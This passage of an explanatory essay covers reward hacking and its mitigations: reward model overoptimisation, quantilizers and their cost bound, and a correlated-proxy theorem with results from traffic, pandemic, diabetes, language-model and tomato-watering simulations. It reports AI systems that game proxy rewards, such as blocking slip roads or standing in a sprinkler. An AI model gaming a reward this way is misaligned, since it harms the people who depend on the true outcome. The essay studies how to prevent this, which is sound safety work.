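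The limit comes from this model's extreme assumption that comparing two answers reveals nothing about answers that were never compared, so the best estimate for each of those is the overall average. Real reward models generalise better than that, but the formula still matched the researchers' experiments. The labels again came from a model rather than people, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplying up to 300,000 comparisons to proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), which accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of its variation, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.

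These results suggest that a penalty can prevent overoptimisation if designers match the permitted divergence to their data and the reward model makes no enormous errors. Designers can't easily check for such errors, because by definition they seldom appear in a sample. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to get worse with AI agents that run for a long time.

### Drawing from the best tenth

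Jessica Taylor proposed a different precaution in a paper on what she called quantilizers. It guarantees a limit on expected harm even if the AI's idea of its goal is badly wrong. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the motivation. An AI that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for anything else might accidentally cause a crash.

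A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P over actions, such as the actions people would take in its place. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with each action's probability under P multiplied by 1/q. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers ties at the cut-off, and in every case the probability of an action x is at most P(x)/q.

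The guarantee follows in one line. Let c(x) be the cost of action x, including harms that the utility function leaves out, and suppose no cost is negative. Then

expected cost ≤ the sum of (P(x)/q) × c(x) over all x = (expected cost under P)/q.

If q is 0.1 and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. The proof never uses the utility function, so the bound holds no matter how wrong that function is.

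*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. If there are 1,000 apples and the rotten one looks the best, an AI that maximises appearance always takes it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 best-looking apples, so it takes the rotten one only 1 per cent of the time, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

But designers do need to know how harmful the base distribution is, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how they could estimate this or decide how much risk to accept. A thousand records of what people did would probably not include a disaster that happens once in a million attempts. If that disaster has a cost of 100,000, it adds 0.1 to the expected cost under P and raises the bound for q = 0.1 by 1.

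The bound also covers only a single draw. If an AI draws one complete plan from the best tenth of the plans people would make, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. If it instead draws each of ten successive steps from the best tenth, a particular sequence of steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so a series of individually ordinary steps can lead to a situation that people almost never reach.

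### What a correlation guarantees

A quantilizer limits harm but doesn't guarantee improvement. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive such a guarantee by assuming that the proxy reward tracks the true reward in the behaviour designers have in mind. They think designers choose a proxy for this reason. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. But an AI that controls some of the cars and maximises average speed blocks the slip roads, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone trying to join it waits.

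Under their definition, a proxy is any reward function whose correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an AI optimises the proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. The definition doesn't limit how far the two rewards may differ in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

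To measure departure from the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy, which is the share of its time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action (counting earlier steps more heavily). Write μ for the new policy's occupancy and μ₀ for the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = the sum of (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀ over all states and actions.

Their theorem then gives a lower bound:

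gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured from the reference policy's average, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The theorem requires the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect, and the weaker the correlation, the larger the proxy gain the AI needs to justify the same departure from the reference policy.

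We can apply this to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, ranks actions by the proxy and keeps the best fraction q. Its χ² divergence from the base distribution is 1/q − 1. If r is 0.9 and proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the theorem guarantees the following:

| Fraction kept | χ² | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
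|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 1 | 0.798 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Best 25% | 3 | 1.271 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Best 10% | 9 | 1.755 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Best 1% | 99 | 2.665 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

As the AI becomes more selective, the guarantee improves up to a point and then falls sharply, even though the proxy keeps rising. A negative guarantee doesn't mean the AI will do harm. If the two rewards were jointly normal, keeping only the best 1 per cent would be the best choice in the table. But a correlation of 0.9 is also consistent with a proxy that fails badly on those actions, and the guarantee has to hold in that case too.

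Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the traffic simulation and four other settings. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored the political cost of some decisions about lockdowns. In a diabetes simulation, it put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. A language model learned from a small reward model while a larger one supplied the true reward. And in a simple grid, a robot that should have been watering tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the true reward, with higher numbers better:

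| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
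| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the AI did worse than the reference policy every time. With a χ² penalty on occupancy, it did better every time, and in traffic and diabetes it achieved more than 80 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because they come from the best penalty strength for each method. Designers who can't see the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The theorem gives a value, but they can use it only if they know r.

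The usual KL penalty on actions helped little or not at all in the pandemic and diabetes systems. The diabetes system shows why. An AI that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy accounts for this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing occupancy, but the two differ when an AI holds long conversations or uses tools.

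A χ² penalty is much better than a KL penalty at discouraging answers that the reference policy would almost never give. If the AI makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, the KL penalty on that answer grows with the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7, while the χ² penalty grows with 1,000 itself.

### The price of staying close

The same penalty discourages useful answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Suppose a certain plan would cure a disease, but people would come up with it only once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that imitates people will choose it at most once in 100 million attempts. For the quantilizer to choose it half the time, q can be no more than two in a billion. If costs run from 0 to 1 and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.01, the bound on expected cost is then 5 million, which is uninformative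 because the cost can never exceed 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit. If the only way to improve on the reference policy is to do something it never does, the theorem can't guarantee any improvement. They also prove that, for any imperfect correlation, there are cases where a better policy exists within familiar behaviour but the lower bound never rises above zero. In their pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalty in the table achieved only 11 per cent of the available improvement, and the best penalty of any kind achieved about 21 per cent. Perhaps a good lockdown policy differed greatly from the reference policy, though the proxy may also have been too poor a guide.

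*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers would perform significantly worse than ordinary systems, because they restrict all of an AI's planning and not just the harmful part. It concludes that the added safety doesn't justify the loss in performance. That seems right for an AI meant to discover things, but it is less convincing for one that books restaurants, since a booking from the best tenth of those people would make is probably good enough for Mrs X.

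Designers can also extend the familiar region by collecting new labels as the AI's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that if trainers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels in each, the final true reward is higher by β × d × log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so people must judge the AI's newest behaviour as reliably as they judged its first answers. People can probably do this for summaries and essays, but not for cases like artificial friends, on which Mrs X has no settled view.
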